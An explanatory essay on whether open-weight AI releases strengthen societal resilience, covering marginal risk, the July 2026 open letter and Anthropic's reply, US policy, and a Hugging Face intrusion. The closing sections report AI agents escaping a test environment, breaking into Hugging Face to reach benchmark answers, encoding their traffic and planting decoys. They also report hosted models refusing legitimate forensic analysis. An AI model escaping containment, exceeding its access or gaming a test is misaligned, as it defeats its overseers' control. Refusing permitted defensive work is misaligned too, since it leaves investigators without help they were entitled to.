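# Open-source AI and societal resilience: does wide release of models help a society withstand AI harms?

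## What open release is, what resilience means, and how one could change the other

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about whether to release the strongest models this way. Part of the disagreement is about societal resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand, absorb and recover from harms, in this case harms caused by AI. Defenders of open release argue that it helps more organizations protect themselves, because a hospital, a university or a two-person security firm can study and adapt its own copy of a model. Critics answer that attackers get the same model on the same day and that nobody can withdraw it after release.

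### Open-weight, fully open and hosted models

People commonly call any downloadable model "open source", but strictly speaking, an open-source model comes with its weights, its training code, and its training data or a full account of that data, so that outsiders can see how the developer made it. A Swiss public consortium released a national model with weights, data and code, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Such releases are rare. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The dispute over release is therefore almost entirely about open-weight models.

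Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's service, so the provider can monitor, refuse and withdraw use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to services such as GPT-5's, where customers may fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) but the provider keeps the weights. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are further along the range, among the models that users can download. Many downloadable models carry licence restrictions, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes these as hard to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore.

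One reason people disagree about open release is that nobody can recall a model's weights once others have downloaded them. A hosting site can delete the model, which stops many casual users, but people who already have copies can upload them again. Even a limited release can end this way. Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers on request, and it leaked online a week later (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*). Flaws are also harder to fix. The provider of a hosted model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it. But permanence can also help defenders, because a downloaded model remains available, while providers regularly retire hosted ones.

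The developer also cannot see how people use the model. Someone who runs it on their own machine or a rented general-purpose server sends the developer no data. A third party knows which model is in use only if it runs on a specialised hosting platform, whose operator might agree to help with monitoring. Running the model locally lets a hospital keep patient records in the building, but it also lets a fraudster hide his use from the developer. A fraudster who has the weights can also remove safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. The provider's filters and account monitoring do not come with the download, and further training can undo the refusals that the developer trained in.

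Hosted models can be misused too, because users find prompts that get around the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe merely because it is closed. The provider of a hosted model has an opportunity to notice misuse and cut it off, but outsiders can rarely check how often it does so.

### What a resilient society does

By the definition that Bengio and colleagues use, a society is resilient to the extent that its systems can resist a shock, absorb what gets through, recover afterwards and adapt before the next one. For a reader who wants to follow a single harm through, it is easier to put this in order of time: somebody has to notice the harm, limit it, recover from it and then adapt. (Noticing has no heading of its own in their scheme, where early detection counts as part of absorbing a shock, but little else can start without it.)

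In one kind of telephone fraud, software imitates a relative's voice to ask for money, perhaps for a hospital bill that does not exist. The victim's daughter notices the fraud when she rings her mother about something else and hears of the bill. The bank limits the loss because it holds large transfers to new payees overnight. Recovery means the bank refunds any money that got out and the mother has a working account again within days. To adapt, the family agrees on a password for emergencies, and the bank starts to telephone customers before releasing such transfers. For organisations facing cyberattacks, the measures that Bengio and colleagues list include splitting up networks so that an infection stays in one part, restoring systems from offline backups, and reporting incidents so that others can learn from them.

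Hardly any of this requires an AI model, let alone an open one. AI can help, for instance by flagging suspicious network traffic or finding software flaws before an attacker does. But Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harms. People who defend a release as a contribution to resilience therefore have little to build on when they claim how much the model adds to those measures.

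The meaning of "resilience" is also unsettled. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a tension between coping, which preserves a system as it was, and adaptation, which may change it. A health service that restores the same vulnerable network after every attack copes well but adapts badly, so measuring only its recovery time would overstate its resilience. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience solely as the capacity to adapt, meaning the capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked.

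Their paper also offers a useful way to sort responses. They trace a chain of causes from the development of a capability to its diffusion (its spread to more people and organisations), then to harmful use, initial harm and wider impact. Society can intervene before each of the last three stages. In their example, a criminal uses a language model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, as when the company keeps staff names and contact details off the web. Defence is meant to make the emails fail once they arrive, through staff training, warning tools and tight limits on who can open sensitive files. Remedy reduces the wider impact after a break-in. The company might, for example, have planted false documents on its servers, so that the stolen material is worth less to buyers.

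Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected damage from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. An open release changes the level of spread, and may also strengthen or weaken society's defences. They argue that a society that adapts well can allow more open development, and gain innovation and outside scrutiny from it, while keeping harm tolerable. They also recommend that companies release frontier systems in stages, to give everyone else time to prepare. Defenders of open weights often need the reverse claim, that openness makes society more resilient, which may be true but needs separate evidence.

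### Three questions

Arguments about open release tend to conflate three questions with different answers: whether release increases the number or severity of attacks, whether it increases society's capacity to absorb them, and which effect is larger.

Evidence about attacks does not settle questions about capacity, and neither kind of evidence shows whether open release helps a society on balance. A police report that criminals have adopted an open model is evidence about attacks, but it doesn't cover the defenders who adopted it too. A demonstration that a small hospital can run an open model on its own records is evidence about capacity. Kapoor and colleagues' argument about monoculture also bears on capacity. They argue that when everyone depends on the same model, one flaw can affect everyone at once, as the Meltdown and Spectre flaws did with widely used processors, and that models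 that are easy to customise may spread the risk.

A society can become more resilient and still suffer more harm. Suppose total harm equals the number of attempted attacks, times the share that succeed, times the average harm per successful attack. The figures below are invented.

| Invented society | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Cost of each success | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
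| Before the release | 1,000 | 20% | €100,000 | €20 million |
| Two years later, with the release | 3,000 | 10% | €80,000 | €24 million |
| Two years later, without the release | 2,400 | 15% | €100,000 | €36 million |

Between the first row and the second, defenders use the model to stop a larger share of attacks and recover more cheaply from the rest, which cuts the average cost to society of an attempt from €20,000 to €8,000. This society is more resilient, but total harm is still up by a fifth because attempts have tripled. Total harm would have fallen only if attempts had stayed below 2,500.

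In this invented case, a before-and-after comparison would wrongly count against the release. In the last row nobody released the model, but attackers used older ones, attempts rose anyway, and defenders had less to work with. Compared with that outcome, the release saved €12 million a year. Other numbers could give the opposite result, but a before-and-after comparison still wouldn't isolate the effect of the release, because conditions would have changed without it too.

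### Marginal risk

The name for the harm that a release adds, beyond what people could already do with existing models, tools and information, is marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues gave the idea its most worked-out form in February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading example of an open model. They borrowed from threat modelling in computer security and proposed six steps. Their own illustration, automated search for software vulnerabilities, shows how the steps work:

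1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here these ranged from individual hackers to state-sponsored groups.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers had long used fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed inputs until something breaks.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models. Defenders ran the same search tools on their own code, layered their protections and paid outsiders to report bugs.
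4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The paper's authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with one.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against whatever is new. Language models could extend the reach of a widely used fuzzing tool, which helps the people who maintain the software.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance.

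They concluded that the marginal risk was low. For altered sexual images of real people the same steps led them to the opposite verdict, considerable risk and no easy defence, so the method does not simply favour release. (Several of the authors worked at organisations that publish or host open models, Meta and Hugging Face among them.)

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps, covering dangers from scam emails to biological weapons, and judged the analysis incomplete in six of them. The studies most often lacked a clear comparison with what was already possible without open models. An open model might produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but that information was also on the internet, and a study that did not compare the two could not show what the model added. The studies had in effect examined different steps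 under different assumptions, which partly explains why their readers kept arguing about different things. Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that an incomplete analysis may still be correct, and that a lack of proof that open models added risk does not prove they added none.

Kapoor and colleagues' assessment is now out of date, especially on the fourth step. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, reported that they had used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Their test is not evidence of widespread crime, but an analyst who worked through the steps today could not give the same answers as Kapoor and colleagues.

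As its authors admit, the framework offers no way to weigh the marginal risk of a release against its marginal benefits, ignores the downsides of withholding a model, and cannot deal with dangers that nobody has thought of. Bengio and colleagues add another problem, which seems to me the most serious for policy.

Each new release can look harmless compared with the models already available, and it then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every release added 3 per cent to total risk (another invented figure), ten releases would add 34 per cent, even though no single developer's decision would have looked unreasonable.

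### How far open models trail the frontier

How much a release adds depends partly on how far open models trail hosted ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The gap on that scale was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October 2025 figures were three months and about 7 points, so the gap had not narrowed over the winter.

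Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's hosted Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before Kimi K2.6, scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after it, scored 158.2. The uncertainty interval around each score is more than ten points wide, so the average lag is more reliable than any comparison of two models.

A lag in months is also easy to misread. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates the lag on a different index by counting the months from when any closed model first reached an open model's score until the open model did. By that method GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it matched GPT-5.4, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored nine points higher. A policymaker can use the lag in months to estimate roughly how long a capability stays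 out of general reach, but the gap in points is more useful to a defender who has the best hosted model and faces an attacker with the best open one.

The true lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, though it adds that poor third-party hosting may make open models look worse than they are. Epoch AI estimates that the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October 2026. Hosted frontier models have also advanced since May. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and three Gemini 4 models, all released within ten days and none of them downloadable.

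Chinese developers make most of the strongest open-weight models. The main families in late 2026 were Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and DeepSeek's models. Mistral was the leading European developer. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Mistral and Moonshot published weights that autumn for Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. American models included Nvidia's Nemotron, Google's Gemma and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, and Amazon introduced its first open-weight model in December, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). Developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). That much customisation could reduce the risk of monoculture, but these models all derive from Qwen and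 may share its flaws.

Few people run the models at the top of these rankings. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reported figures from a summer survey by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of downloads from the site, and those above 100 billion for 1 per cent. The largest models need hardware that a school or a small clinic does not own. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. That is a better guide than four months to when people can run a capability on an ordinary computer.

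Even then, someone has to turn access to a model into working protection. This step, conversion, takes staff, computing power, data and deployment. No survey measures conversion directly. The nearest figure comes from a Mozilla survey of more than 950 developers, which found that 79 per cent used open models but only 51 per cent had put them into production, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had no reason to exaggerate that shortfall.

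## The 2026 open letter on open weights and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 the question of whether open models help defenders became a dispute over American policy. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Four days later Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described a renewed push inside the administration to limit Chinese open models. Officials had considered several ways to do this in 2025. One was to put Chinese labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist that would in effect bar Americans from accessing their models without a licence. Another was to make American companies that hosted Chinese models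 liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared the plans would stifle innovation stopped them, but some of those colleagues had since left.

The White House also accused Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, its science director, wrote that the company had accessed banned Nvidia chips in Thailand and had distilled Anthropic's Fable model, meaning it had trained its own model on Fable's outputs (Stan, *White House*, 2026). At the same time, the administration said it supported open-weight models in general, but many technology companies feared a ban.

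They answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it that day in his first post on X. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the following weekend. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not sign, and on 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a post setting out the company's position.

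### The letter's argument

Most of the letter concerns competition, cost and customers' control over their own data. The argument about security fills two paragraphs and comes down to four premises:

1. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable capability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.
2. When many teams have capable models, they find and fix more vulnerabilities.
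3. A society that relies on a few hosted models has a few single points of failure, and outsiders may not notice when one of them fails.
4. Researchers and developers outside the company can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards.

The signatories conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights. They concede that the risks are real, because a developer loses control of released weights and modified versions are hard to trace.

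The open letter cites no study, figure or incident for any of its premises. The nearest thing to evidence is the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and, in the signatories' view, showed that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. That history is mainly relevant to the value of outside scrutiny, so readers have to look elsewhere for evidence on the other premises.

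Evidence that attackers use advanced AI was easy to find that month. The security company Sysdig had just documented JadePuffer, which it called the first known ransomware operation carried out entirely by an AI agent, according to Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. But defenders can rent capable models as well as download them, and the best hosted models were stronger than any open one. On 23 July, British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3 performed significantly below other frontier models on cyber tasks, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). If an attacker has bypassed the safeguards of a hosted frontier model, the company under attack would not match that capability by downloading Kimi K3. The need for comparable capability therefore supports open weights only if hosted services fail defenders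 in some way. They did so at least once that July, when Hugging Face turned to an open model after hosted services had blocked parts of its investigation of a break-in.

The claim about many teams could refer to vulnerabilities in ordinary software, such as a hospital's booking system, or in the models themselves. Either way, many teams can share the work of finding flaws more easily than the work of fixing them. A thousand students with an open model may find a hole in the booking system, but so may an extortionist with the same model, and only the company that maintains the system can repair it for every hospital.

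The signatories left out the best example of a single point of failure, which had happened six weeks earlier. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Customers lost access for nearly three weeks, until 1 July, although there had been no technical failure or theft.

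An organisation running a downloaded model would have noticed no interruption. But Anthropic's customers could also protect themselves by switching to OpenAI or Google. A second hosted supplier guards against one company failing, but helps less against a government that can send every supplier the same order. Open models can also fail together, because the many models derived from Alibaba's Qwen may share its flaws.

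Even if all four premises are true, they establish only that open models help defenders. Attackers get the models too, and the letter doesn't compare the two effects. To show that release makes a society safer on balance, the signatories would also need the premise that broad access helps defenders at least as much as it helps attackers. Amodei focused his reply on that missing premise.

### What Amodei rejected and what he asked for

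Amodei's post for Anthropic begins by denying that the company has ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are valuable to businesses, developers and researchers. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

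He opposes a ban because he thinks it would not reduce the dangers he fears. His main worry is that authoritarian governments will build models more powerful than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights, and the worst model might be one that a government trains in secret for its own army. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and serious alignment problems, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of these risks than closed ones because developers cannot easily guard them, monitor their use or withdraw them. But he argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce these risks, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

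Amodei disagrees with the signatories on security. He denies that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

The signatories wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", without the word "necessarily", so Amodei rejected a stronger claim than theirs. But without that stronger claim, their premises do not show that release makes society safer overall. Amodei also gives little support for his own position. His one example is biology, where he worries that attackers could move far faster than any defence. He gives none from cybersecurity, the field the signatories had in mind.

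Amodei asks for three measures instead of a ban: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Testers would look for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He accepts that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective, and thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons. He does not assume that open models would fail the tests, and mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make them safer.

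Testing would settle less than Amodei hopes. A tester can find out whether a model writes working attacks on hospital software, but no test of the model can show whether hospitals will use it to repair that software first, because that depends on their staff and budgets. Amodei also doesn't say what should happen to an open model that does badly. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making market access conditional on passing. But Amodei's objection to a ban applies here too, because a criminal can still download the weights from a server abroad.

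Some defenders of open weights accept testing too. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues for openness by default but would, if necessary, require developers of frontier models to obtain outside evaluations and document their decision before release. It objects to restrictions based on low-confidence estimates, and would restrict a powerful open model only if the model posed an unacceptable risk that a less burdensome measure could not reduce. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* goes further, proposing that leading American labs get antitrust relief to cooperate on security and in return release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations.

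The harder disagreement is about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Under the rule in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, the developer could publish, while a regulator more concerned that nobody can recall the weights would make the developer wait. The commentary concedes that the weights can't be recalled but argues that waiting is also harmful, because businesses and public agencies would come to depend on a few firms for a technology they cannot inspect.

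### Who stands to gain

Forlini (2026) argues in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that everyone who spoke against a ban had a business reason to do so. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and it will need new customers if OpenAI and Anthropic switch to their own chips. Replit, a coding platform that builds on other companies' models, benefits when those models are cheap, and its president said the industry would welcome price pressure from Chinese models. OpenAI mostly sells hosted models, but it has reason to fear a government that decides which models a company may offer.

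Anthropic sells access to hosted models at premium prices. It reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 and was preparing to go public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Cheap open models threaten that business, and David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Action against distillation would also help Anthropic commercially. In June the company accused people linked to Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through some 25,000 fake accounts, according to Shivam. Alibaba denied it. Amodei acknowledges that a ban on open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this was never his goal.

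Revenue from closed models cannot fully explain Anthropic's refusal to sign, since Google and OpenAI also depend on it and they signed. The signatories ask policymakers to fund computing power and shared datasets and to hold off on restrictions, but they commit to nothing themselves, so OpenAI could sign and never release another open model.

### How far the software analogy goes

The comparison with open-source software works well until somebody finds a flaw. Suppose a programmer discovers that a popular web server lets strangers read private files. The maintainers change a few lines of code, anyone can check the change, and automatic updates install it on many of the machines that run the server. Some administrators will ignore the fix for years, but most need to do very little.

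Suppose researchers discover that an open-weight model obeys instructions hidden in the documents it reads, so that a stranger's email can make it leak a company's files. The developer can't fix this by correcting a line of code, because the behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together. The developer would normally train the model further and publish new weights, but every existing copy keeps the flaw until its user replaces it. A company that has fine-tuned the old version must also fine-tune the new one and check that it still works for the company's purposes.

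Users' motives matter even more than the mechanics. A company whose model leaks files wants the corrected version. But other flaws hurt people who do not use the model. If a model will write a convincing bank scam for anyone who asks, a fraudster has no reason to replace his copy.

The best defence of the analogy is that a model is only one part of the system that people use. Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists the other parts of an AI agent, including the software that lets a model take actions, the rules about what it may do, the controls that block an action, and the means of recovery. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) makes the same point about GitLab's products. Most of these parts are ordinary software. In the example of the leaked files, the company could keep the flawed weights for now and update the surrounding program so that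 the model cannot send files to unknown addresses. That repair would spread as other software repairs do, and if the code is open, other companies can check it.

This reply works for users who want protection, and they account for much of everyday security. It does not work against fraudsters, who build their own systems without the controls. The history of open-source software is therefore good evidence that openness helps willing users repair what they run, but not that it reduces deliberate misuse.

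### The earlier case for resilience over restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for building resilience rather than pursuing nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful models. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt inventions much more slowly than researchers produce them. Society would therefore have time to adapt.

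They argue that nonproliferation becomes harder to enforce as training gets cheaper and knowledge spreads, and that it makes society more brittle by leaving it dependent on fewer suppliers. As a historical example of the danger of single points of failure, they point to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when many computers shared the same weaknesses. The July 2026 letter gives no historical example of this danger.

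Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that safeguards inside a model can stop much misuse. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a scammer, so the model has no basis for refusing only the scammer. They would rely more on defences outside the model, such as filters that scan incoming email, which work regardless of which model the scammer used.

On cybersecurity, they make the comparative argument that the signatories left out. They argue that wide access often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers find them. This is plausible for a software company that can fix its own code the same day, but less so for a hospital that has to wait for a supplier's patch and then for a quiet night to install it.

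Their support for open models depends on their forecast. They group open releases with policies that make sense if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control, so a reader who expects such a system soon has less reason to agree. Slow adoption has drawbacks as well as benefits for resilience, because hospitals and town councils that take years to put AI to use will also take years to use it in their own defence, while criminals can adopt it without going through procurement.

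### What the Open Secure AI Alliance has produced

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 30 other companies on 27 July, three days after the letter. They aimed to build and share open tools for AI safety and cybersecurity, a larger commitment than signing a letter. Google and OpenAI did not join.

The founding members contributed some of their own work, as Shivam describes. Nvidia offered a framework for monitoring and governing AI agents, and Microsoft offered tools that use several agents to search for software bugs. Hugging Face contributed a safer format for storing models, while IBM and Red Hat contributed work on verifying that nobody has tampered with a software update. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). At the Black Hat security conference,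 the alliance presented its SAFE proposal and open tools for securing agents, as Kerravala reported in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (2026). On 14 September the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the alliance had joined it.

Under the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), organisations would report AI incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would promptly warn anyone affected, and its analysts would turn recurring failures into controls that others could adopt. If it worked, SAFE would help a society notice harms and adapt to them. It would not need open weights, because companies that use hosted models can also report near misses. In September, SAFE was still a request for comments.

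Model Risk Bench, a more finished product, came out on 1 December. Nvidia developed it with Microsoft and alliance partners, and it combines shared definitions of risk, tests for measuring it and further training to reduce it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. The suite is publicly available on GitHub. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has built the suite's list of risks into a safety index that compares open and closed models on both harmful and legitimate requests, so that a model cannot score well by refusing everything.

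The signatories predicted that outsiders would develop safeguards, and Model Risk Bench is an example. It gives developers a practical way to test open models and train them to be safer. But users can undo that training in their own copies, and it is too early to know whether the suite reduces actual incidents.

### What Washington had decided by December 2026

The administration did not ban open models. On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing new models before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies can submit closed models voluntarily, and an explicit clause says that nothing in the framework restricts open models that developers have already released. The White House did not plan to publish the text, so outsiders have had to rely on people who have seen it. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which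 relays American press reports, adds that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, and that open models might face review later if their capabilities increase sharply.

Amodei asked for mandatory tests for open and closed models, but the government adopted voluntary tests for closed models only. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is also voluntary. It commits them to safety policies, audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

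The administration did little to promote open weights either. Its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security leaves them out, as Stan noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026).

The administration was also cautious about blacklisting Chinese developers. In June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the administration had listed no Chinese developer of open models over distillation. Members of Congress were considering two narrower measures, both still proposals in October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from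 buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar listed Chinese developers' models from the Department of Defense, along with models fine-tuned or distilled from them. Under either measure, a company that had built a security tool on Qwen could lose government customers, but a private hospital could keep using the tool.

The binding measures that followed in November concerned chips. Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for exports to Thailand, where Kratsios said Moonshot had found its chips, and to four other countries, as Morrison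 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) welcomes the rule as a way to stop Chinese AI firms from using American chips remotely. Four days after the rule took effect, the department put a Singapore unit of Alibaba on the Entity List, citing the risk of chip diversion, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*.

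These measures fit Amodei's call to keep powerful chips out of China, and they do not restrict the publication of weights, as the signatories wanted. They could still affect defenders who rely on open models, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones. If those companies have fewer chips for training, their next models may arrive later or be weaker, which would affect attackers too.

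## How Hugging Face investigated an AI-driven intrusion with an open model

The signatories of the July letter could point to an attack that had ended eleven days earlier. From 9 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had set them a benchmark called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software, and had reduced their usual refusals for the test (OpenAI, 2026). The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers and broke in to get them. They reached five datasets of solutions to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model or dataset.

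The attacking models were closed. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells as a hosted service, and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to the prototype. The case therefore provides no evidence about attacks with open models, but it does support Kapoor and colleagues' warning about closed models.

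### From detection to reconstruction

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security alerts, and several signals together pointed to a break-in. The disclosure does not name the model, so the detection is not clearly evidence for the benefits of open weights.

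Hugging Face's fuller forensic report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), came out on 27 July. According to noze's account of it, detection worked less well than the first disclosure suggested. Several security tools had raised alerts, but the system did not connect them or raise their priority during the attack. The agents did 44 per cent of their work on Saturday 11 July and took their last action on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

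A more destructive intruder could have done great damage over that weekend. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the forensic report and noticed that the agent had sent every destructive cloud command as a trial run that changed nothing.

The security team then had to find out what the intruding agents had done. The log held about 17,600 events, which would take a person six days to read at one every thirty seconds, without sleep. Most of the actions had failed and some were decoys, so the team mostly needed to find the few that mattered. Hugging Face used AI agents to rebuild the timeline, list traces that would help staff recognise the intruder elsewhere, identify the credentials it had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Finding the credentials was urgent because a stolen password works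 until somebody changes it. It was also hard because the intruder had encoded its traffic. According to noze, the team found four times as many stolen secrets after decoding the traffic as it had with a simple scan.

The team first tried hosted frontier models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. The first disclosure did not name these models. The forensic report identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini quotes it. That wording suggests they did some of it. The first disclosure mentioned "providers" in the plural, but neither Forlini nor noze reports a refusal by any other company's model.

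The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). The model was less than a month old. According to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2*, it came out on 16 June under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. Hugging Face ran a compressed version on its own infrastructure and used it to decode the intruder's traffic and build an interface for reading the log.

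Hugging Face estimates that its first reconstruction of events took hours instead of the usual days, though the forensic report took another two weeks. The estimate is the company's own, but a later exchange also suggests that it responded quickly. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

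Some press reports gave the open model too much credit. For example, Shen (2026) was headlined *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*. Hugging Face claims only that GLM-5.2 analysed the log, which helped the company recover from the attack rather than stop it. Most of the time saved also came from using AI at all, so a hosted model might have been just as fast if it had answered the questions.

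### Why the hosted models refused

An investigator who pastes evidence of an attack into a chatbot can look like an attacker. Suppose she finds a scrambled command in a log and asks what it does, which systems it could reach and whether it would have worked. A criminal whose attack has just failed could ask the same questions about the same command, so the safeguard faces the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor described with the marketer and the scammer. According to noze's account of the forensic report, the safeguards on Opus and Fable treated analyzing an exploit the same way as launching one.

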